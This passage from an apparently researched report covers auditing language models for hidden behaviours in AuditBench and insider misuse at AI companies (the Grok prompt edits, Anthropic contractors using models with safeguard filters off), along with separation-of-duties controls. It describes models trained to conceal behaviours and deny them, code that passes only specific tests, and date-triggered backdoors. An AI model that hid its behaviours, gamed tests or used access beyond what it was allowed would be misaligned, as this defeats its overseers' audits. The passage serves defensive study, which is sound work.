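In 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tested both kinds of access in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional model, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one version gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and normal feedback to everyone else, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions.

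Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method had the models imitate conversations with the confessions edited out. The other, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions and worked better. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession, the researchers made 56 models.

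Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, acted as the investigator. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right. They ran 16 investigations of every model with each of 13 tool configurations.

The basic configuration was ordinary chat with the option to add to the system prompt. The other 12 each added something to it. Three tools changed the format of the conversation. "Prefilling" supplied the first words of the model's answer, "user sampling" had the model write the user's next message, and "text completion" removed the chat format. Each also came in a "scaffolded" version, in which a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. Another configuration supplied summaries of conversations held by Petri, the automated auditor.

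The last five used white-box access. They were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering vector, and the "logit lens", which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. These are the overall success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues give:

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
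| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three format tools, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were black-box, but they require more access than a chat window provides. Staff can often remove the chat format or write the first words of a model's answer, while users of closed models usually can't. On these figures, combining that access with varied prompts added 22.5 percentage points. The format tools did not help without scaffolding. AuditBench didn't test ordinary chat with scaffolding, so it's unclear how much of the gain an outsider could get just by sending more varied questions.

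### How the training method changed the results

White-box tools helped with some of the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the same weaker training, and they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models trained with KTO. Even where they helped most, they did far worse than scaffolded text completion, which found 86.6% of the behaviours in the same models.

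The training method often mattered more than the tool. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in only 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and then received KTO training. On that group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

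An auditor of a real model doesn't know which group, if any, the model resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, so a behaviour that developed gradually during normal training could be harder to find.

### Evidence that investigators failed to use

Several tools produced good evidence that didn't lead to better guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap".

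The simplest cause was that the investigator never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. When the investigator had prefilling, it often made the model begin with words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding avoided both problems by producing a large batch of varied inputs every time.

Tools could also distract investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of these investigators used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They identified one model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 with chat alone, but identified another's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering models towards honesty was worse because it made them admit to faults they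 didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

The gap also reflected a lack of good hypotheses. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Someone who had seen models cheat this way before might have recognised the hint immediately.

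When the investigator did follow up a clue, it could do very well. With chat alone, it found one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 and activation oracles to 14, though two of the scaffolded black-box tools reached 15. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Scaffolded user sampling worked because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

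Haiku 4.5 was not a leading model even when AuditBench appeared, and a better investigator might close some of this gap. People may also do better. In 2025, researchers found that skilled human testers broke through models' defences more successfully than automated attacks did, including attacks that used the models' internals. But human audits are hard to repeat, because people can't forget an answer they have learned.

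### Training access and a model's history

AuditBench partly supports Casper and colleagues. An audit that succeeds 58% of the time, with ten guesses allowed, is not rigorous. Until they knew whom it served, black-box auditors also missed the narrow secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted. But reading and steering activations, two of the main uses of white-box access, didn't fix these shortcomings.

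Fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues also count as white-box access, looks more promising. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small trained addition that gets a model to report behaviours it has learned. The adapter identified hidden behaviours in AuditBench better than any of the earlier black-box or white-box methods. An auditor needs permission to modify a copy of the model to use it.

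Kane and colleagues use fine-tuning differently. They train the model on open examples of a suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small, random part of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should need less change to show it everywhere. They measure this with a ratio:

**Recovered elicitability = behaviour score after limited training ÷ behaviour score after full training**

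For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, training 5% of the adjustable weights gave a ratio of 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code. The ratio was 0.00 for lashing out and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the automated search had not found in the model. The method also distinguished seven of AuditBench's smaller models from the original model they were built on. The auditor has to suspect the right behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. A practised user might have spent months learning those triggers. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

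Knowing a model's history can help even more. While checking 11,060 investigations, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some of their models finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. An outsider could have noticed this too, but Sheshadri and colleagues could also open the training data, where they found that an average of 11.2% of the KTO examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of invented replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

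### How long familiarity lasts

A new version of a model can make old knowledge useless. *Prompt Migration* (2025), which describes moving a business search product to newer models, quotes OpenAI's warning that prompts tuned for other models might not work immediately with GPT-4.1, because it followed instructions more closely. Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic similarly told developers to remove instructions asking for a verification step, because the new model checks its work without them. AI companies publish this kind of knowledge because customers need it, so some of it reaches people outside their staff.

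Some habits carry over from one model to the next. The trick in the Opus 5 forum post also seemed to work on Opus 4.8. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found a 65% overlap between the glitch tokens of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which used the same tokeniser. But the overlap was only 34% between two sizes of Llama 2, which also shared a tokeniser. If 65% of a model's quirks carried over to each new version, about 42% would remain after two versions and 27% after three.

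Good prompts seem to transfer better than that, though not reliably. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts for chess puzzles on one model and tried them on others. Of 49 transfers, 31 improved the results, 16 made them worse and two changed nothing. The prompt that helped its own model most worsened the results of five others. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the shortest version that still worked. One model's shortened prompts worked on all five other models, while another's worked on none. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) looked for prompts that made creative writing more varied. On three models, prompts found on other models produced 84% to 112% of the gains in variety and novelty that came from prompts found on the model itself. On a fourth, they produced only about two-thirds of the gain in variety.

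These experiments mostly moved prompts between different models rather than between successive versions of the same model. The prompts also contained general advice about the task, which should transfer better than knowledge of a particular model's quirks. An employee who knows what changed between two versions can better guess which old habits to test again.

Employees can use a new model for weeks or months before outsiders can, but outsiders soon have far more conversations with it. If an odd reaction occurs on average once in a million conversations, the chance of it occurring at least once is about 5% in 50,000 internal test conversations, but over 99% in 5 million conversations with the public. Users also bring languages, jobs and problems that the staff may never have thought of. Somebody still has to notice the reaction and tell others, though, and many users will take it for an ordinary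 mistake.

Employees who leave take what they know about a model's habits with them. Casper and colleagues suggest that staff may be more likely than outside auditors to pass this unwritten knowledge to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Those who stay can learn from the forums where users compare notes, but users can't read the company's internal messages, so staff can keep their own discoveries private.

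## Cases of insiders misusing their position

Someone who had spent years learning how a model behaves could use that knowledge against its users. But the insiders whom companies and prosecutors have accused so far mostly used simpler means, such as editing rights, a work laptop or a hidden microphone. Juries have convicted some of them, while the case against others rests only on a company's statement or a criminal charge.

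### Grok's system prompt in February 2025

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on his social network X. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Shortly before, Grok had named both men as leading sources of misinformation on X. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking for approval. The company removed the instruction, but no outside source has confirmed its account of who added it and why.

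The edit required permission to change the prompt but almost no understanding of the model. It was a sentence in ordinary English that any user could have typed into a chat. The employee's position mattered because it let them add that sentence to the start of everyone's conversations at once.

Removing it did not fully restore the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April in which Grok still did not name Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or a change to how the software picks words. A routine model update or different search results might also explain the change, so this is weak evidence of further interference. But it shows how little anyone can rule out by reading the system prompt. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when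 someone asked for more openness about xAI's other controls.

### "White genocide" on 14 May

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. According to xAI's statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies.

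For several hours, Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in conversations about unrelated topics. One user asked about a baseball player's statistics and got them, followed by a discussion of white farmers. A question about a picture of a dog produced a similar answer. When users complained, Grok apologised and then often returned to the subject of South Africa.

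Whoever wrote the instruction seems to have misjudged Grok, which apparently treated an instruction about one subject as relevant to every message. People noticed within hours, and political influence works better when nobody notices it. Testing the new prompt on a few unrelated questions would probably have revealed the problem.

The next day, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect of the temporary prompt, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". The explanation is plausible, but the text of that prompt came from Grok, and models sometimes make up such text. By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

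xAI did not name the person responsible. It also did not explain how someone could get that much access to the prompt without anyone noticing at first, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out. The word "unauthorized" therefore needs some care. Musk had repeatedly promoted claims of a white genocide himself, and The Decoder sees the change as part of a pattern of steering Grok towards his views. If a senior person had asked for it, the case would look less like a rogue employee and more like a clumsy attempt at a secret loyalty. No public evidence shows who asked for it, if anyone did.

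### Whether xAI kept its promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

xAI published Grok's prompts within days. Heise online found that they contained mostly technical instructions and no sign of political influence. In early July, reporters could see from the published files that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported.

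On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI later blamed an update to the code around the model, which had added instructions to the bot and made it more likely to echo extremist posts by X users. xAI said the update ran for 16 hours.

This is a poor sign for the other promises. xAI already had a review process before May, and said someone had bypassed it. The company didn't describe the July update as unauthorised, so either its reviewers approved the update or the new checks didn't cover that code. A round-the-clock monitoring team should also have noticed that Grok was praising Hitler well before the sixteenth hour. xAI may have improved the checks and the monitoring since, but outsiders can't inspect either. They can read the published prompt, but they have to trust that Grok actually receives it.

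### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

Also in July 2025, users of the newly released Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Simon Willison, a software developer, asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering.

Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to look for the views of xAI or Musk. xAI said the behaviour was unintended. By xAI's account, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, identified xAI as its maker, and looked for what the company or Musk thought. xAI then added an instruction for Grok to base its answers on its own analysis.

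If that is right, the July behaviour needed no insider, because the model's ordinary training was enough to give its owner's views extra weight. In May, by contrast, somebody had used their editing access to push one political message. A user who saw only the answers could hardly have told misuse from accident. The visible search and the published prompt support xAI's explanation, but they don't rule out that somebody rewarded this habit in training. Checking that would require the training records, which xAI's staff have but the public doesn't.

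### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, rumours spread in China that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had sabotaged the training of a large language model. The most dramatic versions involved 8,000 graphics chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars.

ByteDance said that an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with training for a research project, and that it had dismissed the intern in August. It called the rumoured losses greatly exaggerated and said that its commercial models were unaffected. In November it sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to the company, the intern had denied responsibility and blamed other interns. The lawsuit does not prove the company's allegations.

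Anonymous posts claimed that the intern had slipped harmful code into colleagues' training runs, making their experiments fail for no obvious reason. This would require access to shared computers and a good knowledge of the training software, but not much insight into how a model behaves, because ruining a training run is far easier than getting a particular result from it.

This intern probably had such insight into models but, if the accusation is true, had little need for it. The intern was lead author of a paper on image generation that won a best-paper award in December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

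### The Google engineer

In March 2024, the US Department of Justice announced that it had charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with four counts of stealing trade secrets (*Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). Prosecutors alleged that he had copied confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. They later expanded the charges, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

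Ding stole more than 2,000 pages describing Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. His job gave him permission to read such documents. He pasted their contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to his own account. He did this for about a year, mostly without attracting attention.

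Google noticed some later uploads in December 2023, and Ding signed a statement saying that he had deleted the files. A few weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of a start-up in a public speech to investors in Beijing. It locked his laptop and searched his network activity records, which revealed the earlier copying. Security staff also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China. Anomaly detection is meant to catch unusual transfers like these, but Google found the earlier ones only after learning of the speech.

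Ding's theft could have helped a competitor build its own AI systems, but it gave him no way to change the output of Google's models. The case is therefore evidence about the security of secrets rather than about insiders' power to steer models.

### The recorder at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, US prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of trying to obtain secrets with a hidden audio recorder. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. On 9 October, the FBI arrested the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked at the company since July 2025.

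*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a security team found the device while sweeping the room. Prosecutors say that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room but that cameras recorded him near it on several dates. He allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where leaders met. He also allegedly used his wife's account to ask a chatbot about building a recorder and encrypting its recordings.

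The company says it restricted his access to its systems and to parts of the office while the FBI investigated. He allegedly still got back into the conference room on 5 October and looked behind the television, but the recorder was no longer there. Prosecutors also say he left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a similar recorder elsewhere in the office.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting oral communications. His trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese news report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

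The FBI's director initially described the case as an attempt to capture conversations about "super intelligence technology", but prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage or stealing trade secrets. On 24 November, the judge released him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said at the hearing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

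The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence for the trade-secrets theory. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. The judge's remark concerned bail, so it does not establish Alfozan's guilt or motive.

OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Even if the whole accusation is true, he would have used his ability to move around the building and look up meetings rather than knowledge of a model. Recordings of executives might reveal a company's plans or technical progress, but they wouldn't let the listener change a model's answers.

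### Anthropic's contractors

Contractors can be insiders too, and they are often vetted less than employees. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed two incidents on the platforms where outside workers write and rate conversations with its models.

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that a few contractors had an API key, a code that lets software use its models. The contractors had obtained the key by exploiting a flaw in a data-collection platform and then used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which they could access for about two weeks. It ran without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons.

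Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the security blog ai.rud.is, the contractors got no weights or customer data, and the access did not run through Anthropic's main production service. The contractors needed some understanding of the data-collection platform, but once they had the key, they could use the models like anyone else.

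That month, Fortune (2026) reported a similar incident in which members of an online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. One of them reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of earlier ones. It is unclear whether this is the incident in the risk report.

The other disclosure involves far more people but no proven misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Together they produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had left the vetting to outside vendors and, according to The Next Web, admitted that someone with dangerous intentions could probably have got a job at one.

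A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records of what they would have flagged, so nobody could find a suspicious conversation without going back to the transcripts.

When Anthropic did go back, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors it had asked to attack its safeguards as a test. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safeguard tests. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

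That result is fairly reassuring, although it depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised the dangerous conversations. But Anthropic said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

A malicious contractor's advantage would have come entirely from having permission to use the feedback platform. A question that was refused in the public product could get an answer there, even if the contractor didn't realise that the filters were off.

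### A rigged lottery

Two cases from older software differ in that the insiders had written the programs they abused. Eddie Tipton was head of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplied American lotteries with computers for picking random numbers. He also wrote some of the number-picking software.

Tipton added code that made the lottery numbers predictable in evening draws on three dates a year, if the date fell on a Wednesday or a Saturday. For those draws, he could narrow millions of possible combinations to a few hundred, and he and people he knew could buy tickets for them. Between 2005 and 2011, they won prizes in five states.

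A tester who tried the program on a random evening would have had little chance of meeting these conditions:

**3/365 × 2/7 ≈ 0.23%**

Tipton had in effect built a backdoor triggered by the date, active on about 1 evening in 425. A tester who ran the software on one of those evenings would still have seen numbers that looked random, because only someone who knew the method could tell that they were predictable. A testing laboratory had approved the software.

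Tipton was caught because of a ticket bought in Iowa that won a $16.5 million jackpot in December 2010. The people who tried to claim the prize would not say who had bought the ticket. Investigators released security-camera footage of the purchase in 2014, nine years after the first rigged draw, and Tipton's colleagues recognised him. Experts later found the hidden code on a machine from an earlier draw in Wisconsin. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a sentence of up to 25 years.

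### A kill switch tied to one employee's account

Davis Lu wrote software in Ohio for Eaton, a power-management company. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access, he planted code that crashed servers and deleted colleagues' files.

He also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock everyone else out if the company disabled his account. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the system that managed employees' accounts. In September 2019, Eaton put him on leave and disabled his account, and thousands of users around the world lost access.

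A federal jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in August. Investigators had traced the crashes to code running under his user ID, and the name of the kill switch probably weakened his defence.

Closing an account is the usual remedy when someone abuses their permissions. Lu planted code that would run when his employer closed his account, so he needed permission to plant it but not to set it off.

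### What the AI insiders needed to know

None of the AI cases depended on an unusual understanding of a model. The people who changed Grok's prompt needed permission to edit it. Ding needed permission to read documents, and the recorder at OpenAI required somebody with access to the building. Anthropic's contractors exploited a flaw in the software around the models. The ByteDance accusation comes closest to involving specialist skill, but that skill would have been in working with the software used for training.

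Only the Grok edits changed what a model told the public. The other cases involve copying secrets, trying to record them, disrupting research or using a model without permission. The known evidence of insiders steering a working commercial model is therefore limited to two prompt edits at one company, and the public has only that company's account of who made them.

Tipton and Lu had more precise control than someone who edits a system prompt, because ordinary software follows its code. Tipton could work out the likely winning numbers before a draw, but nobody can predict a model's answers that exactly after editing its system prompt. The May edit produced a result its author surely didn't want. A trained backdoor with a secret trigger would be the nearest equivalent to Tipton's code and would restore some of that precision, but none of the known cases at AI companies involved one.

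People who are careless or misunderstand a model can still do more harm than they intend. Anthropic's risk report rates the danger from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, partly because few people would want to cause a catastrophe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objects that someone could easily introduce a flaw for one purpose and cause something much worse. Grok's remarks about the Holocaust may be a small example, if they did result from an instruction about South Africa. Trouble seems more likely to come from an employee with modest aims and too much confidence in a prompt than from a saboteur who understands the model perfectly.

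### The cases nobody has found

Most of these cases came to light because something visible happened. Grok replied to a post about baseball with text about farmers, Eaton's employees couldn't log in, and Ding gave a public talk. OpenAI's sweep is the clearest example of a routine search that found something before its effects exposed it. An insider who gave a model a slight bias and never boasted about it would have been much less likely to appear on this list.

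A simple example shows how much this could distort the picture. Suppose that insiders carried out 10 blunt acts and 10 subtle ones, and that investigators discovered 90% of the blunt acts but only 5% of the subtle ones. On average, the public would know about 9 blunt cases and 0.5 subtle ones:

**Subtle share of known cases = 0.5 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 5%**

Known cases of insider misuse would mostly involve crude methods whether or not skilled insiders were also at work, because subtle acts are harder to detect. In an invented example, insiders commit 10 crude acts and 10 subtle ones, and investigators detect 90% of the crude acts but only 5% of the subtle ones. Half of the real cases would then be subtle, but almost none of the known ones. If there were 40 subtle acts instead of 10, investigators would find 2 of them, which would still be only 18% of the known cases.

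Skilled sabotage of a model would probably be hard to detect. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report the results of a programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. They warn that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says that its protections for model weights are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, and that no leading developer's protections are.

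The programme also found that models can develop weaknesses that resemble planted backdoors even when nobody planted them. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans. Investigators who find a suspicious trigger may therefore not know whether someone put it there on purpose. Similarly, Grok 4's attention to Musk's opinions looked deliberate but may not have been.

Companies also don't disclose some of the cases they find. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but commented publicly only after the rumours in October. Two of the entries here come from Anthropic because it chose to publish a risk report, so they don't show that its contractors behave worse than other companies' contractors. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most for AI security. Sharing information about incidents came second,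 after a national strategy for deterring attacks.

Hidden cases may still be rare. Most of the insiders in these cases seem to have wanted to make money, take revenge or send a political message, and simple methods were enough. Somebody who can edit a system prompt has little reason to spend months designing a backdoor, unless they need the change to stay secret or to outlast their job. The known cases are good evidence that ordinary permissions are enough to do harm, but much weaker evidence that insiders with a deep understanding of models have stayed honest.

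| Case | Access used | Understanding needed | Harm | How it came to light | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Right to edit the system prompt | Very little | Shielded Musk and Trump from criticism | Users read the prompt | xAI blamed an employee |
| Grok, May 2025 | Access to the system prompt | Very little | Spread a conspiracy theory for hours | Users saw the answers | xAI called it unauthorised and named nobody |
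| ByteDance, 2024 | Shared training computers | Training software | Disrupted a research project | Online rumours, which ByteDance partly confirmed | Accusation and lawsuit; intern denied it |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Permission to read internal files | Technical knowledge of chips and data centres | Loss of trade secrets | A talk in Beijing, then network records | Jury convicted Ding |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Entry to the building; meeting information | Offices and recording equipment | Possible recording of confidential talks | Security sweep | Charged; pleaded not guilty |
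| Anthropic API key, 2026 | Contractor accounts and a software flaw | The data-collection platform | Unauthorised use of models | Outside tip | Anthropic confirmed it |
| Anthropic filters, 2025–2026 | Ordinary contractor access | None | No clear misuse found | Anthropic disclosed it | Safety gap, not proven misconduct |
| Lottery, 2005–2011 | Writing the number-picking software | Detailed knowledge of the program | Fraudulent prizes in five states | Video of a ticket purchase | Tipton pleaded guilty |
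| Eaton, 2019 | Developer access to servers | Detailed knowledge of company systems | Crashes, lost files and a mass lockout | Systems failed | Jury convicted Lu |

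## Dividing access among staff

An employee edited Grok's instructions in February 2025 without asking anyone. Many other insiders in the known cases also acted alone, using access their employers had given them. Security staff have three standard ways to limit what one person can do with such access, all much older than AI.

Least privilege means giving people only the access their current work requires, and taking it away when the work ends. Separation of duties means splitting a task so that nobody controls all of it. A firm might let one clerk approve invoices and another pay them, so that neither alone can invent a supplier and send it money. Two-person authorisation means that a sensitive action can't go ahead until a second authorised person approves it.

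These rules mainly limit what staff are permitted to do. They can also slow the spread of secrets by letting fewer people open the files, but they don't affect what an employee already knows.

### Weights, training data, system prompts and filters

Few jobs at an AI company require a copy of the weights. A researcher studying activations can use a program that runs the model and returns the numbers, without being able to download the model. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to give researchers tools like this, with no direct access to weights. Anyone who did need access would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware security device and get another employee's approval. The access would then be temporary and as narrow as possible. The company also planned to restrict who could see its training techniques and settings, secrets that an employee could take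 to a competitor.

Training data is harder to protect with a second approver, because nobody can read trillions of words. The approver can check where the text came from, read the code that filters it and look at a sample, but a random sample will rarely include any of a few hundred poisoned documents. Separation of duties may help more. The insider in the LASR experiments could edit the data and also knew which defences the company used. A company can at least try to keep the people who can edit the data from learning which defences it uses.

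System prompts are the easiest to review because they are fairly short and in plain language. A second employee could have read the sentence protecting Musk and Trump in a few seconds and asked why it was there. The reviewer also has to see any code that adds text to the prompt, or an insider can put the instruction in that code instead.

People who want safety filters switched off often have a good reason, such as testing the underlying model. But an exemption for a few testers can spread to other people or outlast the test, as the long gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms showed. The approver should therefore limit each exemption to a particular group and set an end date. The person who requested the exemption should not be able to extend it.

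The same thinking applies to sensitive information outside the model. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers think the alleged recording at OpenAI shows a need for tighter controls on employees' access to such information. Strict rules about model weights would not have prevented someone from placing a recorder in a conference room.

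### One change, from request to release

Suppose a company's model refuses to tell farmers how to store pesticides safely, and an engineer wants to fix this with some extra training. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, suggest dividing such work among teams. One team writes the model specification, a document that describes how the model should behave. Another writes general code for turning a specification into training examples, a third uses that code to make the examples, and a fourth trains the model. The pesticide fix might then go as follows:

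1. The engineer files a request that describes the problem. Someone from the specification team confirms that the model is supposed to answer such questions.
2. A data engineer generates 2,000 examples with the shared code. She can propose them but can't add them to the approved dataset. A colleague reads some of them, searches the rest for anything unrelated to pesticides, and approves the set.
3. The training team starts the run. Its software accepts only approved datasets, and its members can't edit them.
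4. Testers check that the new model answers the farmers' questions and still refuses to help someone poison a neighbour. They choose the tests themselves and don't show them to the data engineer.
5. Two release engineers approve the new weights for 1% of conversations, then for everyone. They keep the old weights in case they have to go back.

A dishonest data engineer could still slip in training examples that praise a particular pesticide company. But her colleague might read one of them, and the testers might notice that the new model praises the company. She also can't choose easier tests or release the model to customers herself.

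A backdoor with a secret trigger would be more likely to get through, because the testers would see a normal model. The best chance of stopping the backdoor would be at the second step, when her colleague reads the examples. Dividing the work gives the company several chances to catch a bias but perhaps only one to catch a well-hidden backdoor. Davidson and colleagues argue more generally that someone confined to one team would find it much harder to insert a secret loyalty than someone who could influence every stage. They accept that two people could conspire to write and approve the necessary code.

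Companies also need a faster route for emergencies, such as a model that starts insulting customers at night. If a single engineer can use that route for any change, a dishonest one can call an ordinary change an emergency.

### How much a second approver helps

Suppose 300 people can request and approve changes, and three of them are corrupt and would approve anything the others asked for. One of the three makes a harmful request, and software picks the approver at random from the remaining 299. Two of those are corrupt:

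**Chance of a corrupt approver = 2 ÷ 299 ≈ 0.7%**

That looks like excellent protection. But suppose that honest approvers are careless 20% of the time and click "approve" without reading:

**Chance of approval = 0.7% + (99.3% × 20%) ≈ 20.5%**

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from honest people. If the company found and dismissed both accomplices, the chance would fall only to 20%. Halving the carelessness would cut the chance to about 10.6%.

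So far, every approver who reads a request properly also recognises the harm. That is optimistic, because the requester may understand the change much better than the approver does. Suppose that careful approvers miss the problem half the time:

| Situation | Chance that the harmful request passes |
|---|---|
| Honest approvers always read and understand it | 0.7% |
| 20% of honest approvals are careless | 20.5% |
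| The same, with two approvers who decide independently | 4.2% |
| One approver; 20% are careless, and careful ones miss the problem half the time | 60.3% |

The 50% figure is invented, but an approver can't recognize some poisoned data by looking at it, such as the number lists used in subliminal learning. The approver may do better to ask how the requester made the data, then have someone else regenerate it with the approved code.

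A second approver also helps less than the table suggests if they see the first approver's name and assume that person checked the request. The calculation also holds only if approvers are chosen at random. If requesters can choose their own, a corrupt requester will pick an accomplice or a colleague who approves requests without reading them.

Rejections also need consequences, because an insider can try again. At 20.5% per attempt, five separate attempts give an insider about a 68% chance that at least one will pass. Repeated attempts become much harder if the first careful approver reports the request instead of just declining it.

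Least privilege reduces the number of people who can make the request. If only 30 of the 300 need access, and corruption is unrelated to who needs it, there is about a 73% chance that none of the three corrupt employees will have it. But a person who wants to misuse a system may try to get a job that gives them access, which would lower that chance.

### Anthropic's "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders

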